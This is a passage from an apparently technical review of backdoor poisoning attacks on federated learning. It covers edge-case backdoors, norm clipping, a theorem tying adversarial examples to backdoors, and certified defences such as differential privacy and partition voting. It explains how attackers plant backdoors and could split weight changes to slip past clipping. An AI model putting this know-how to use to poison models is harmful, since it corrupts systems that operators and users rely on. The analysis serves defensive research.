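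The main remaining difference is the choice of 7s. Nearly every honest client trained on ordinary 7s, but none had Swedish ones. The Swedish set was also smaller and more uniform, and Sun and colleagues had already found narrow backdoors easier to plant than broad ones. The simulated clients may also have affected the results. Wang and colleagues distributed the digits at random in uneven proportions, so their clients differed in which digits they held but not in handwriting. It is hard to say which side that favours.

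Lycklama and colleagues tried to reconcile the two findings and came close to isolating the cause. They attacked ordinary 7s and Swedish 7s in the same simulation, with the same network, an attacker in every round, and a clipping bound of 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates. On these digits the bound was between 0.24 and 0.86, much tighter than either earlier team's. The backdoor on ordinary 7s stayed below 10% success throughout training, while the one on Swedish 7s reached 50% after 75 rounds. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. The backdoor on green cars stayed below 10%, and the one on Southwest planes reached 50% after 500 rounds.

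They then added an artificial pattern of pixels to the ordinary 7s. This raised the backdoor success rate by more than 85%, even though the underlying digits were as common as before. A trigger can turn a common input into a rare one, which suggests that the important distinction is between common and rare inputs, not between trigger and natural backdoors. The distinction is not absolute, since *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) reports effective backdoors that use natural features from the ordinary distribution, such as sunglasses.

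In the same experiments, clipping still stopped a single scaled-up update from planting the backdoor on Swedish 7s, as it did on ordinary 7s. Without a norm bound, the backdoor planted by such an update almost disappeared within a few rounds on ordinary 7s but lasted at least 200 rounds on Swedish 7s. Clipping therefore forces an attacker who targets rare inputs to take part in training repeatedly. Lycklama and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle in a large deployment, where they estimate that the attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients.

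### What the reviewers questioned

The NeurIPS area chair judged Wang and colleagues' paper technically sound, and the reviewers were favourable overall. But one reviewer raised two doubts about how much the experiments show.

The reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper found the construction of edge cases "loosely defined", and said that almost any images from outside a digit dataset would look just as improbable as the Swedish 7s. The reviewer also asked how the idea differed from the semantic backdoors of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues replied that a semantic backdoor need not use rare inputs. Aeroplanes against a blue sky, for example, are a natural group of images but a common one. They said that inputs of a wholly different type would work for an attack but would be of little practical use, because nobody asks a digit reader to classify photographs of animals or cars.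 They agreed that building a good edge-case set is not trivial.

Part of this reply is close to circular. They suggested that an earlier data-only attack using cars with racing stripes had failed because such cars were not rare enough, and they treated the success of their own attacks as evidence that their inputs were rare. Rarity cannot explain that success if the success is the evidence for rarity. The estimated densities make the argument less circular, and the later experiments do so even more, because Lycklama and colleagues changed the target while keeping the set-up fixed, and Dai and Li changed the data honest clients held while keeping the target fixed.

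The reviewer also wondered whether the noise was "correctly calibrated", since main-task accuracy had hardly dropped and the reviewer had expected a defence with differential privacy to limit any one client's influence. Another question was whether clipping provided the same user-level guarantee as McMahan and colleagues' method, which it does not, since clipping adds no noise. The authors replied that they had tuned clipping to keep accuracy reasonable, at about 90% on EMNIST after 500 rounds, and that heavy noise did stop the attack but reduced accuracy too much.

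A rough calculation suggests that the doubt was reasonable and that the set-up left little room to do better. In the CIFAR-10 test, the standard deviation of the noise went up to about 0.003. With a clipping bound of 2 and ten equal clients, one client could move the average by 0.2, nearly 70 times that standard deviation. Noise strong enough for real privacy guarantees would have had a standard deviation of about 0.2 on each weight. Over the network's roughly nine million weights, its total length would have been about 600, against at most 2 for any client's update, and no model could have learned anything with that much noise.

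But with 1,000 clients in a round, one client could move the average by only 0.002, and noise within the tested range would have matched that shift. The experiments therefore show that weak noise is unreliable when rounds are small, but they do not test user-level differential privacy at the scale where it is practical.

### How far the claim goes

Wang and colleagues state that they do not claim their attacks defeat every defence. One of them, Kartik Sreenivasan, was less guarded on a personal web page about the paper, writing that "we finally conclude the saga" of papers on whether federated learning is vulnerable to backdoors.

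Some later defences did considerably better against the same type of attack. *FLAME* (2021) describes a system that removes outlying updates, clips the rest and adds noise. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of an edge-case backdoor from 42.8% to 4.0%, while main-task accuracy fell from 84.3% to 79.3%. In *Defending the Edge* (2025), the backdoor succeeded 89.8% of the time with no defence, 84.3% with Multi-Krum, 13.8% with FLAME and 9.7% with FLTrust. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset, and it kept main-task accuracy within two points of the undefended model's.

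The gap between 42.8% and 89.8% without any defence shows how much the strength of an edge-case attack depends on the set-up. The attack is also older than FLAME and FLTrust, so these figures are little evidence of how either system would fare against a backdoor designed to evade it. Both systems also compare individual clients' updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides from the server.

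## What does the theorem linking adversarial examples to backdoors prove?

Wang and colleagues' experiments test particular defences against particular backdoors, so they used a proof to make a claim about defences in general. They proved that if small changes to certain inputs can fool a network, then a change of limited size to the weights of one layer can plant a backdoor on the same inputs. The proof requires a layer at least as wide as the number of data points, which the network in their main image experiment lacked. It also shows only that backdoored weights exist near the current ones, not whether an attacker can steer training to them.

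### The statement

The theorem concerns a fully connected network, in which each layer multiplies its whole input by a matrix of weights. Between layers, the network applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices are W₁, W₂ and so on, and W stands for all of them. Each matrix has norm at most 1, so multiplying a vector by it never makes the vector longer.

The set D contains ordinary inputs with their correct labels. The set D_edge contains the attacker's targets, each paired with the wrong label the attacker wants, and |D_edge| is the number of targets. The network f_W has ε-adversarial examples if every target x has some change ε(x), shorter than ε, for which f_W(x + ε(x)) is the attacker's label. A backdoor exists if, with some other weights W′, the network gives every ordinary input its correct label and every unchanged target the attacker's label.

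For a chosen layer l, let a(x) be the vector that enters it when the network's input is x, and let X be the matrix whose rows are these vectors for all the inputs in D and D_edge. Let ρ be the smallest singular value of X, here meaning the length of the shortest vector formed by combining the rows with coefficients whose squares add up to 1. The value of ρ is zero if one row is an exact combination of the others, and small if one row nearly is, so it measures how distinct the inputs are at layer l. Wang and colleagues assume that XXᵀ is invertible, which is equivalent to ρ being above zero.

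Under these conditions, if ε-adversarial examples exist, then a backdoor exists that changes only layer l, and the size of the change satisfies

‖Wₗ′ − Wₗ‖ ≤ ε · √|D_edge| / ρ

The upper bound is small when slight input changes fool the network, when the attacker has few targets, and when layer l separates the inputs well. The theorem also gives a lower bound, explained after the proof.

### The proof

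The idea is to make the network compute for each unmodified target what it used to compute for the adversarial version. The new weights of layer l therefore have to satisfy two sets of equations:

Wₗ′ a(x) = Wₗ a(x) for every ordinary input x in D

Wₗ′ a(x) = Wₗ a(x + ε(x)) for every target x in D_edge

All the other layers stay as they were. An ordinary input then produces exactly the same final output as before, and a target produces the output of its adversarial version, which carries the attacker's label. (Ordinary inputs keep their old labels even where those were mistakes, so the argument assumes that the network was already right on D.)

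Write Δ for the change Wₗ′ − Wₗ, and e(x) for a(x + ε(x)) − a(x), the shift that the adversarial change causes at the entrance to layer l. Subtracting the old outputs from both sets of equations gives Δ a(x) = 0 for ordinary inputs and Δ a(x) = Wₗ e(x) for targets. Together they form one matrix equation,

Δ Xᵀ = Wₗ E

where E has the column e(x) for each target and a column of zeros for each ordinary input. The smallest solution is

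Δ = Wₗ E (XXᵀ)⁻¹ X

Multiplying both sides by Xᵀ on the right confirms it, because XXᵀ then cancels its inverse. (Wang and colleagues define Δ the other way round, which puts a minus sign out of place in their equations but affects no lengths.)

The last step is to bound the three factors. Wₗ has norm at most 1 by assumption. The earlier layers' matrices also have norm at most 1, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so no earlier layer can lengthen the difference between two vectors. Each e(x) therefore has norm less than ε. E has |D_edge| such columns, so the square root of the sum of its squared entries is at most ε√|D_edge|. The last factor, (XXᵀ)⁻¹X, has norm exactly 1/ρ. Multiplying the three bounds gives the upper bound.

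The theorem measures Δ by its operator norm, the most that a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. Norm clipping limits the Euclidean length of the whole update. For a single matrix, this length is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, which can be larger than the operator norm. The same proof also bounds the Frobenius norm of Δ, because the middle factor E already enters by its Frobenius norm. When only one layer changes, the Frobenius norm of that change is the length of the whole weight change, as Evans and Tanner (2026) note in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*, so the bound and the clipping limit use the same measure of length.

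For the lower bound, take a target x and an ordinary input x′ and subtract their equations. This gives Δ(a(x) − a(x′)) = Wₗ e(x), and since Δ cannot stretch a vector by more than its norm,

‖Δ‖ ≥ ‖Wₗ e(x)‖ / ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖

The lower bound is the largest such ratio over all pairs. The numerator in the printed theorem is the layer's whole output, Wₗ a(x + ε(x)), but the proof uses only the change in output. A small example shows that the printed version is false.

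### An example with two weights

For example, a single-layer network might have two weights, (0.9, 0.1), and one output, where a positive output means "plane" and a negative one means "truck". The ordinary input (1, 0) gives 0.9 and the target input (0, 1) gives 0.1, so the network labels both as planes. Adding (−0.2, 0) to the target gives (−0.2, 1). The output is then −0.18 + 0.1 = −0.08, so the network labels the changed target as a truck.

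The backdoored model must still give 0.9 on (1, 0), so its first weight must be 0.9. It must give −0.08 on the unmodified (0, 1), so its second weight must be −0.08. The new weights are therefore (0.9, −0.08), a change of length 0.18.

Here X has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so ρ = 1, and the upper bound is 0.2 · √1 / 1 = 0.2. The adversarial change shifts the output by 0.18 and the two inputs lie √2 apart, so the lower bound is 0.18 / √2 ≈ 0.127. The actual change of 0.18 falls between the two bounds.

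The printed lower bound fails when the weights are swapped to (0.1, 0.9) and the boundary between the labels is set at 0.89. The same input change then lowers the target's output from 0.9 to 0.88, which flips its label. A weight change of 0.02 also flips the label of the unmodified target. But the printed formula gives a lower bound of 0.88/√2, or 0.62, on the weight change, which is larger than even the upper bound of 0.2.

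The corrected lower bound doesn't limit every backdoor either, because it covers only weight changes that reproduce the chosen adversarial output exactly. In the original example, the attacker needs the target's output to be negative, but it doesn't have to be exactly −0.08. Moving the second weight from 0.1 to just below zero is enough, and that change is only slightly larger than 0.1, which is less than the "lower bound" of 0.127. A defender therefore cannot rely on the bound as a minimum distance.

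The lower bound does show why similar inputs are hard to separate. Suppose the target lies close to the ordinary input, at about (0.995, 0.099), and the boundary between the labels is at 0.8. Then ρ falls to 0.07 and the upper bound rises to about 2.9. To lower the target's output by the same 0.18 without changing the output for the ordinary input, the second weight has to fall by 1.82, ten times as much as before. Wang and colleagues take this as indirect support for edge-case backdoors, since a rare input is likely to differ from ordinary ones.

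### How many rounds clipping adds

A clipping bound M limits one attacker among n equal clients to a change of M/n per round, so a backdoor at distance d takes at least dn/M attacked rounds, unless the honest updates happen to push the same way. With M = 3 and 30 clients, the limit is 0.1 per round. The change of 0.18 then takes at least 2 attacked rounds, the change of 1.82 takes at least 19, and a change as large as the upper bound of 2.9 would take at least 29. An attacker who takes part in every tenth round would need 281 rounds to make those 29 attacks. With 1,000 clients per round and the same bound, the minimum is 60 attacked rounds for 0.18 and about 950 for 2.9.

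These numbers are minimums, which honest clients can raise by undoing the change. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the attacker took part in every round at exactly this limit of 0.1, and the backdoor still did not build up. The theorem does not include honest clients, but its construction indicates when they will counteract the change.

When a client trains on an input x, the step changes layer l by a matrix of the form g a(x)ᵀ, where g is a vector that depends on the error. The overlap between that step and the backdoor is gᵀΔ a(x). Δ a(x) is zero for every ordinary input, so honest training on ordinary data doesn't reverse the backdoor within that layer. In the two-weight example, training only on (1, 0) leaves the second weight at −0.08, but training on a correctly labelled copy of (0, 1) raises it. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, honest training likewise "erases" the backdoor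 once honest clients hold some of the rare examples. In a real network, honest training also changes the earlier layers and therefore a(x), so the backdoor can fade even without those examples.

The upper bound also grows with the square root of the number of target images. For the Southwest Airlines backdoor, the attacker had 784 training images, counting the rotated copies, so the bound is 28ε/ρ. Fifty attacks in 500 rounds, each moving the model by up to 0.2, could move it by up to 10 in total. Even if the theorem's conditions held, it would guarantee a backdoor within that distance only when ε/ρ is below about 0.36. Wang and colleagues give no value of ρ for this network.

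### Is any layer wide enough?

The matrix X has a row for every data point and a column for every number that enters layer l. If it has more rows than columns, some row must be a linear combination of the others, so ρ is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. Layer l must therefore take in at least as many numbers as there are ordinary inputs and targets together. The NeurIPS area chair's summary of Wang and colleagues' paper omits this condition and describes the result as showing that models prone to adversarial examples are vulnerable to backdoors.

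One reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper did question the condition. The activations of neural networks tend to have low rank and to be highly correlated, the reviewer wrote, and this would make the upper bound vacuous. The authors replied with a test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a fully connected network of width 2,000 and picked 1,000 images at random. The matrix of raw pixels had rank 574, but after the first layer the rank was 1,000, so XXᵀ was invertible. (A matrix multiplication alone can't raise the rank, so the increase must come from the ReLU.)

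The test shows that the condition can hold when the number of examples in the sample is half the layer's width. But MNIST has 60,000 training images, thirty times that width. The reply also reports the rank but not ρ, and a matrix can have full rank while ρ is so close to zero that the bound is useless.

Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment is far from meeting the condition. Eight of the network's nine layers are convolutional. They apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so an attacker can't choose the entries of the full matrix freely. The final layer is fully connected and takes 512 inputs, so X would have 512 columns and 50,784 rows (50,000 training images plus the 784 targets).

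An attacker could apply the theorem to a smaller D, for instance 400 ordinary images and 66 targets, which a layer of width 512 might accommodate. The backdoored network would then give the old output on those 400 images, but the theorem would not cover the other 49,600. Its guarantee that the main task survives weakens as D includes less of the ordinary data.

A network that fails the condition can still be vulnerable, because invertibility is sufficient for the construction but not necessary. Evans and Tanner show that a prescribed change in a layer's outputs is possible exactly when a linear combination of the layer's inputs can produce that pattern of changes across the data points. If the vectors of the ordinary images fill only 300 of the 512 dimensions, for example, the attacker has 212 dimensions left in which to change the weights without affecting any ordinary image. If they fill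 all 512, any change to the weights alters the layer's output for at least one ordinary image. The low rank that troubled the reviewer therefore violates the stated assumption but gives the attacker more ways to change the weights without affecting ordinary images.

Even then, an attacker doesn't need exact outputs. Ordinary images only have to keep their labels, and their outputs can move a little without crossing a decision boundary. Evans and Tanner show that when no exact solution exists, the same formula, with a generalised inverse in place of the ordinary one, gives the change with the smallest squared error. They also point out that requiring exact outputs can force a very large weight change for a negligible effect when the wanted change depends on directions that are nearly absent from the data. A real attacker can skip those directions, so a tiny ρ may make the theorem's bound far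 too pessimistic.

Depth may affect the condition too. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* reports that batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, prevents the rank of hidden activations over a batch of inputs from collapsing. The result is about random initial weights, so it is only suggestive about trained networks. Wang and colleagues removed all batch-normalisation layers from their CIFAR-10 network because such layers can harm accuracy in federated learning.

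Without the assumption that every matrix has norm at most 1, the upper bound is multiplied by the product of the norms of layers 1 to l. Five layers of norm 2 would make it 32 times as large. Dividing all the weights by 2 would satisfy the assumption without changing any label, but it would also shrink the vectors a(x) and therefore ρ.

### Backdoors without adversarial examples

If XXᵀ is invertible, the equation for Δ has a solution for any outputs the attacker wants the targets to have, so the network is flexible enough to memorise the attacker's labels. Without using adversarial examples, the attacker could take any input that the network already labels "truck" and choose Δ so that every target has the same output at layer l as that input. A backdoor therefore exists whenever XXᵀ is invertible and the network gives the attacker's label to at least one input.

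The theorem is therefore informative about how far the weights must move to create a backdoor, rather than whether one exists. In the two-weight example, the input (−1, 0) has output −0.9 and counts as a truck. Making the target (0, 1) produce the same output takes a weight change of 1.0, or ten attacked rounds at 0.1 per round. Using the adversarial example instead reduced the change to 0.18 and the attack to two rounds. When small adversarial examples exist, a smaller weight change is guaranteed to be enough for a backdoor, so norm clipping gives less protection.

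The theorem gives only an upper bound on that distance, so a backdoor may lie much closer. Garg, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, searched for nearby backdoors directly. They further trained existing networks to respond to a trigger while keeping their other predictions, and after every step they pulled each weight back to within a fixed distance of its original value. For CIFAR-10, the trigger was a blacked-out 5 × 5 pixel patch that made the network classify the image as a dog. For text, it was an extra word at the start of the sentence.

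| Network | Largest change per weight | Length of change, relative to the weights | Accuracy before and after | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 1.76% | 91.5% → 86.8% | 18.1% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 4.20% | 91.5% → 87.3% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 2.90% | 93.3% → 89.3% | 75.4% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 5.65% | 93.3% → 92.0% | 99.9% |
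| Word-CNN, subjective or objective sentences | 0.01 | 0.47% | 88.0% → 88.5% | 100% |

The backdoors were close to the original weights in every case, and closer for the deeper image network than for the shallower one. But the tightest limits on distance did restrict the search, and they lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several points. Converting these percentages into rounds requires the length of the weight vector. If it were 50, the 5.65% change would have length 2.825 and take 29 attacked rounds at 0.1 each. A better search might find a shorter change.

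None of this relied on adversarial examples. *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021) gives other conditions for a small backdooring change to exist. The trigger must be strong, and it must sit on features that vary little in ordinary data, such as the blank corner of a picture or an infrequent word. This fits the construction above, in which Δ doesn't affect ordinary inputs because it acts only in directions they don't use.

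The theorem also covers changes to only one layer, but a federated attacker has no reason to stop at one. Evans and Tanner trained a ten-layer linear network on 1,000 points, flipped the label of one point and retrained the network with a penalty on changing the weights. The norm of the total weight change shrank as they allowed more layers to change.

They also prove a lower bound that holds for any weight change in any number of layers, which the bound of Wang and colleagues does not. Let γ be the margin, the gap between the score of the correct label and the next highest score, and let K be a number such that moving the weights by a distance d changes the vector of scores by at most Kd. Then any change that flips the label has length at least

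γ / (√2 · K)

This minimum distance is guaranteed, but it can be very small. For one image and a ResNet18 network, the margin was 2.55 and K was about 564, so the guaranteed distance was 0.0032. Under clipping with a limit of 0.1 per round, an attacker could move the weights about thirty times that far in a single round. The label flipped when pruning (setting small weights to zero) had moved the weights by between 0.073 and 0.091, which is also within the limit for one round. Evans and Tanner had deliberately trained this network to misbehave after pruning, so an ordinary network may be more stable. But the example suggests that such a certificate would add little protection to norm clipping.

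### What robustness to backdoors implies

Wang and colleagues summarise their theorem as showing that robustness to backdoors implies robustness to adversarial examples. This is the contrapositive, which exchanges the two halves of the statement and negates both. In exact form, it reads as follows. Suppose the conditions hold and no change to layer l of length r or less produces a backdoor for D and D_edge. Then at least one target has no input change shorter than

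r · ρ / √|D_edge|

that gives it the attacker's label. If every target had such a change, the theorem would produce a backdoor within distance r.

This is much weaker than adversarial robustness in the usual sense. It rules out small adversarial examples for all the targets at once, but 65 of 66 targets could still have them. It concerns the label the attacker chose for each target, although Wang and colleagues note that the proof also works when any wrong label will do. The guaranteed size can also be tiny. For 66 targets, the number in the experiment with Swedish 7s, and r = 1, it is 0.12 when ρ = 1 and less than 0.01 when ρ = 0.07.

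Applying the theorem to one target at a time gives a stronger conclusion. If no backdoor exists within distance r even for a single input x, then x has no adversarial example smaller than rρ, where ρ now comes from the ordinary data plus x alone. A defence that could guarantee this for every input would make the network adversarially robust, though the amount of robustness would vary by input. It would be close to zero for any x whose vector at layer l is nearly a combination of those of the ordinary inputs.

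The premise can hold. *CLIBE* (2024) analyses a two-layer text classifier on a simplified data distribution and finds that no small change to a clean model's weights makes it misclassify text as the attacker's label, though such a change does exist for a backdoored model. However, the premise is false at distances of a few per cent for the networks that Garg and colleagues tested.

Other researchers have studied the converse, whether backdoors imply adversarial examples. For trigger backdoors this is partly a matter of definition, because a small trigger that changes the label is an adversarial example for the backdoored model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, for any task, a backdoor can give an efficiently trained model adversarial examples. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves for a linear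 classifier that an adversarial change to a backdoored model's input points partly along the trigger, and concludes that the two are very similar. The bound guarantees less than that, because as the number of poisoned examples grows, the part of the change guaranteed to lie along the trigger approaches 0.38 of the change's length, which allows an angle of 67 degrees between them. Edge-case backdoors need no change to the input, so a model can have one without gaining any adversarial examples from it.

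### From nearby weights to a training run

In the theorem, a network is robust to backdoors if no backdoored weights lie near its own. An operator wants a different kind of robustness, in which dishonest clients can't steer training to such weights. Norm clipping limits how fast an attacker can move the model towards backdoored weights, but doesn't change which weights lie nearby. The theorem's contrapositive therefore doesn't apply to defences of this kind, or to the training procedures that researchers have proved resist poisoning.

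An attacker who controls its own updates could in principle use the proof to insert a backdoor by computing Δ, dividing it into pieces that fit the clipping bound, and submitting one piece in each round it joins. It would need the vectors a(x) for the honest clients' data, or a good approximation from its own. It would also have to recompute Δ as honest training changed the model. The theorem treats the other weights as fixed, so it doesn't guarantee that the distance stays short. Wang and colleagues' attackers instead trained on mislabelled data. Their success is separate evidence from the theorem, and they achieved it on a network to which the theorem doesn't directly apply.

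In very small cases, training does get close to the smallest possible change. Evans and Tanner took a five-layer network that sorted points in a plane into four classes, computed the smallest change to each layer that would flip one point's class, and then trained each layer separately to do the same. For the last two layers, training found changes of 0.110 and 0.112, against minimums of 0.104 and 0.105. With a weaker penalty on moving the weights, training overshot, and the change to the last layer was 0.406. This task is much easier than planting a backdoor, because training had to flip only one point and did not have to preserve the labels of any others.

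A short distance can help the defender too. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts federated defences by how far malicious updates deviate from honest ones. Clipping and outlier detection work best against large deviations. Small deviations get past them but leave a weakly planted backdoor, which the server may be able to remove by training the finished model a little more on clean data. The paper supports this with informal reasoning and experiments, including one in which further training on 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images removed a trigger backdoor planted by one of 20 clients.

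This seems to conflict with the calculation that training on ordinary data doesn't push against Δ. But Fenaux and colleagues used a schedule with a high learning rate, which changes all the layers considerably, and their attacker trained its backdoor without trying to place it in directions that ordinary data leave unused. An attacker who can only supply false data has even less control over which directions its backdoor uses, because the client's normal training program sets the weights.

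## Can training resist poisoning if the model stays open to adversarial examples?

Some training methods provably keep a prediction the same whatever dishonest clients do, provided there are only a small number of them, even when the trained model has adversarial examples. But these methods usually reduce accuracy, and their guarantees are probably weakest on rare inputs, which are the ones Wang and colleagues attack.

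### Robust models and robust training

Wang and colleagues' theorem is about a finished model, but an operator needs a training procedure that dishonest clients can't manipulate. Let A be a training procedure and A(C) the model it produces from a set of clients C. The procedure resists k dishonest clients on an input x if A(C) and A(C′) give x the same label for every set C′ that differs from C in at most k clients. The input stays fixed in this definition, whereas adversarial robustness is about how a fixed model responds to changes in the input.

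Nobody can plant a backdoor in a model trained only on trusted data, because no attacker takes part in the training, but the model can still have adversarial examples. This refutes the broad claim that any system safe from backdoor attacks must be adversarially robust. It doesn't refute the theorem, which would only imply that backdoored weights lie close to this model's weights. That may well be true, but nobody can move the model to those weights.

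Wang and colleagues could fairly reply that the example avoids the problem, because the point of federated learning is to learn from clients the operator can't vouch for. A better test case is a procedure that lets dishonest clients take part and still limits what they achieve.

### The guarantee from differential privacy

Training with user-level differential privacy is one such procedure. Its definition limits the effect of a single client. For k dishonest clients, imagine adding them one at a time. Each addition multiplies the previous bound by e^ε and adds another δ. If an unwanted outcome has probability p without them, its probability with them is at most

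e^(kε) · p + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

Suppose that training without the attackers would produce a model that mislabels a certain aeroplane in 1% of runs. With ε = 0.5 and k = 2, the factor is e, so the attackers can raise that rate to at most 2.7% if δ is zero. The second term can matter in small federations. It adds almost 0.8 percentage points when δ = 0.0029, a value used in the experiments below. With ε = 8, a single attacker gets a factor of 2,981. The bound then exceeds 100% and is uninformative, unless the failure rate without the attacker was below about 0.03%.

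The bound holds whatever method the attackers use, so it covers edge-case backdoors as well as triggers. But it requires a trusted server to clip the updates and add the noise. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, if clients add their own noise, dishonest ones can fake it so that it cancels out in the sum.

The same mathematics can give adversarial robustness if the noise is added at prediction time instead of during training. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) discusses PixelDP, which adds noise to each input and averages the resulting predictions. This limits the effect of changing a few pixels, while noise during training limits the effect of changing a few clients, and neither guarantee covers the other kind of change.

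### How many attackers can private training withstand?

Xie and colleagues turned the privacy bound into two kinds of certificate. The first, certified prediction, concerns the label of a single input. They train the model many times with fresh noise and average its confidence in each label. Let F₁ be the average confidence in the top label and F₂ that in the runner-up. At worst, k attackers can divide F₁ by e^(kε) and multiply F₂ by the same factor. If δ is zero, the top label therefore stays on top as long as

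k < log(F₁ / F₂) / (2ε)

With confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.2, so two attackers cannot change the prediction. When δ is not zero, F₁(e^ε − 1) + δ replaces F₁ in the formula, and F₂(e^ε − 1) + δ replaces F₂.

Their second certificate, certified attack inefficacy, bounds the attacker's average loss, for example the model's error on backdoored inputs when scored against the attacker's labels. A successful attack makes this loss small. With k attackers, the loss can't fall below e^(−kε) times its value under honest training, minus a term for δ. At ε = 0.5 and k = 2, at least 37% of the original loss remains before subtracting the δ term.

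They tested both certificates on telling handwritten 0s from 1s (MNIST), aeroplanes from birds (CIFAR-10), and positive from negative tweets. Each image task had 200 clients, and the tweet task had 805. The table gives their MNIST results after three rounds with 20 clients per round. The last column applies their formula to an ideal model that is completely confident in every run, which gives an upper limit on what certified prediction could achieve.

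| Noise relative to one client's influence | ε | Accuracy | Most attackers an ideal model could withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 99.7% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.83 | 99.7% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 1.85 | 99.6% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.87 | 98.9% | 3 |
| 1.8 | 0.63 | 97.4% | 4 |
| 2.3 | 0.42 | 89.2% | 6 |
| 3.0 | 0.28 | 72.8% | 8 |

The first row shows why weak differential privacy gets no useful guarantee. With noise at half of one client's influence (a ratio of 0.5), even an ideal model can't get a certificate against a single attacker among 200 after only three rounds. Sun and colleagues probably used a ratio of about 0.15, and Wang and colleagues' strongest noise on CIFAR-10 had a ratio of about 0.015. Both teams also trained for many more rounds, which weakens the guarantee further. Sun and colleagues' clients took part less often, which helps, but not enough to make up for so little noise. The theorem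 therefore doesn't explain any protection that weak noise gives in experiments.

Xie and colleagues could certify MNIST predictions against at most about four attackers, at ε = 0.63. Accuracy was 97.4%, compared with 99.7% without privacy. Stronger privacy raises the upper limit on attackers, but the added noise makes the model less accurate and less confident, so F₁ and F₂ move closer together. Beyond some point, fewer predictions can therefore be certified as privacy increases. The number of certifiable attackers also fell as clients' data became less alike.

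On the harder tasks, the best ε for certification left models of doubtful use, since guessing would be right about half the time when there are only two classes. For telling aeroplanes from birds, the best ε was 0.145, which gave 64.4% accuracy, compared with 81.9% without privacy, even though the network was pretrained on another image collection. For tweets, the best ε was about 0.224, and accuracy at nearly the same ε was 55.3%, compared with 64.3% without privacy.

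The second certificate always improved with more privacy, but this is less encouraging than it sounds, because a model can resist an attacker simply by learning very little from anyone.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly and that have a certificate against a given number of attackers. On aeroplanes and birds at ε = 0.32, it was 48.5% with two attackers, 21.9% with three and 0.35% with five. But when Xie and colleagues ran four actual attacks with five attackers, accuracy stayed above 83%. The certificate covers the worst possible attack, and these four were evidently much weaker. They didn't include an edge-case backdoor.

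Certifying predictions with this method also gives up much of the privacy that the method was designed for. Estimating the average confidences took up to 1,000 separately trained models, and every extra training run uses the clients' data again. Averaging 70 models with ε = 0.145 each gives a total ε of about 10, which is weak privacy.

### Voting over separately trained models

Another approach keeps dishonest clients out of most of the training. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into groups, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its group.

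Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10 for "plane" over "truck". In the worst case, each corrupted group takes a vote from "plane" and gives it to "truck". With 14 corrupted groups the vote is 26 to 24, and with 15 it is a tie. Fewer than 15 corrupted groups therefore can't change the result, however the attacker corrupts them. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result is safe when the number of corrupted groups is less than

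(n₁ − n₂) / 2

An operator sees only the vote after any poisoning, but the argument also applies from that vote back to the one honest training would have produced. If the observed vote is 40 to 10 and the attacker has corrupted fewer than 15 groups, honest training would have given the same winner.

The proof requires a fixed rule that assigns each example to a group based on that example alone, so that adding poison can't move other examples to different groups. Training must also be repeatable, with a fixed order and fixed random numbers, because otherwise a clean group's model could differ from one run to the next.

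Levine and Feizi measured how many added or removed training images each prediction could withstand. Replacing an image counts as two changes. The last column gives the number of changes that the predictions for at least half of the test images could withstand.

| Dataset | Training images | Groups | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
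| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

More groups mean more votes for the attacker to overturn, but each model has less data to learn from. The extra votes justified a small loss of accuracy on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the models became so inaccurate that the certificates got worse too. Even the best CIFAR-10 result sacrifices a lot of accuracy compared with the 91.5% that a single network reached in Garg and colleagues' experiments.

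Much of this loss disappears if the images are trustworthy and only the labels might be wrong. All the models can then learn general features from the whole unlabelled collection. With 1,000 groups, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 changed training labels. A federated operator usually can't trust the images, because dishonest clients control them as well as the labels.

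*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) later refined the method by reusing each example in several models, which gives stronger certificates. It is unclear how much more the method can improve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, if its conjecture is true and the models learn from data as efficiently as possible.

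### Voting with clients instead of examples

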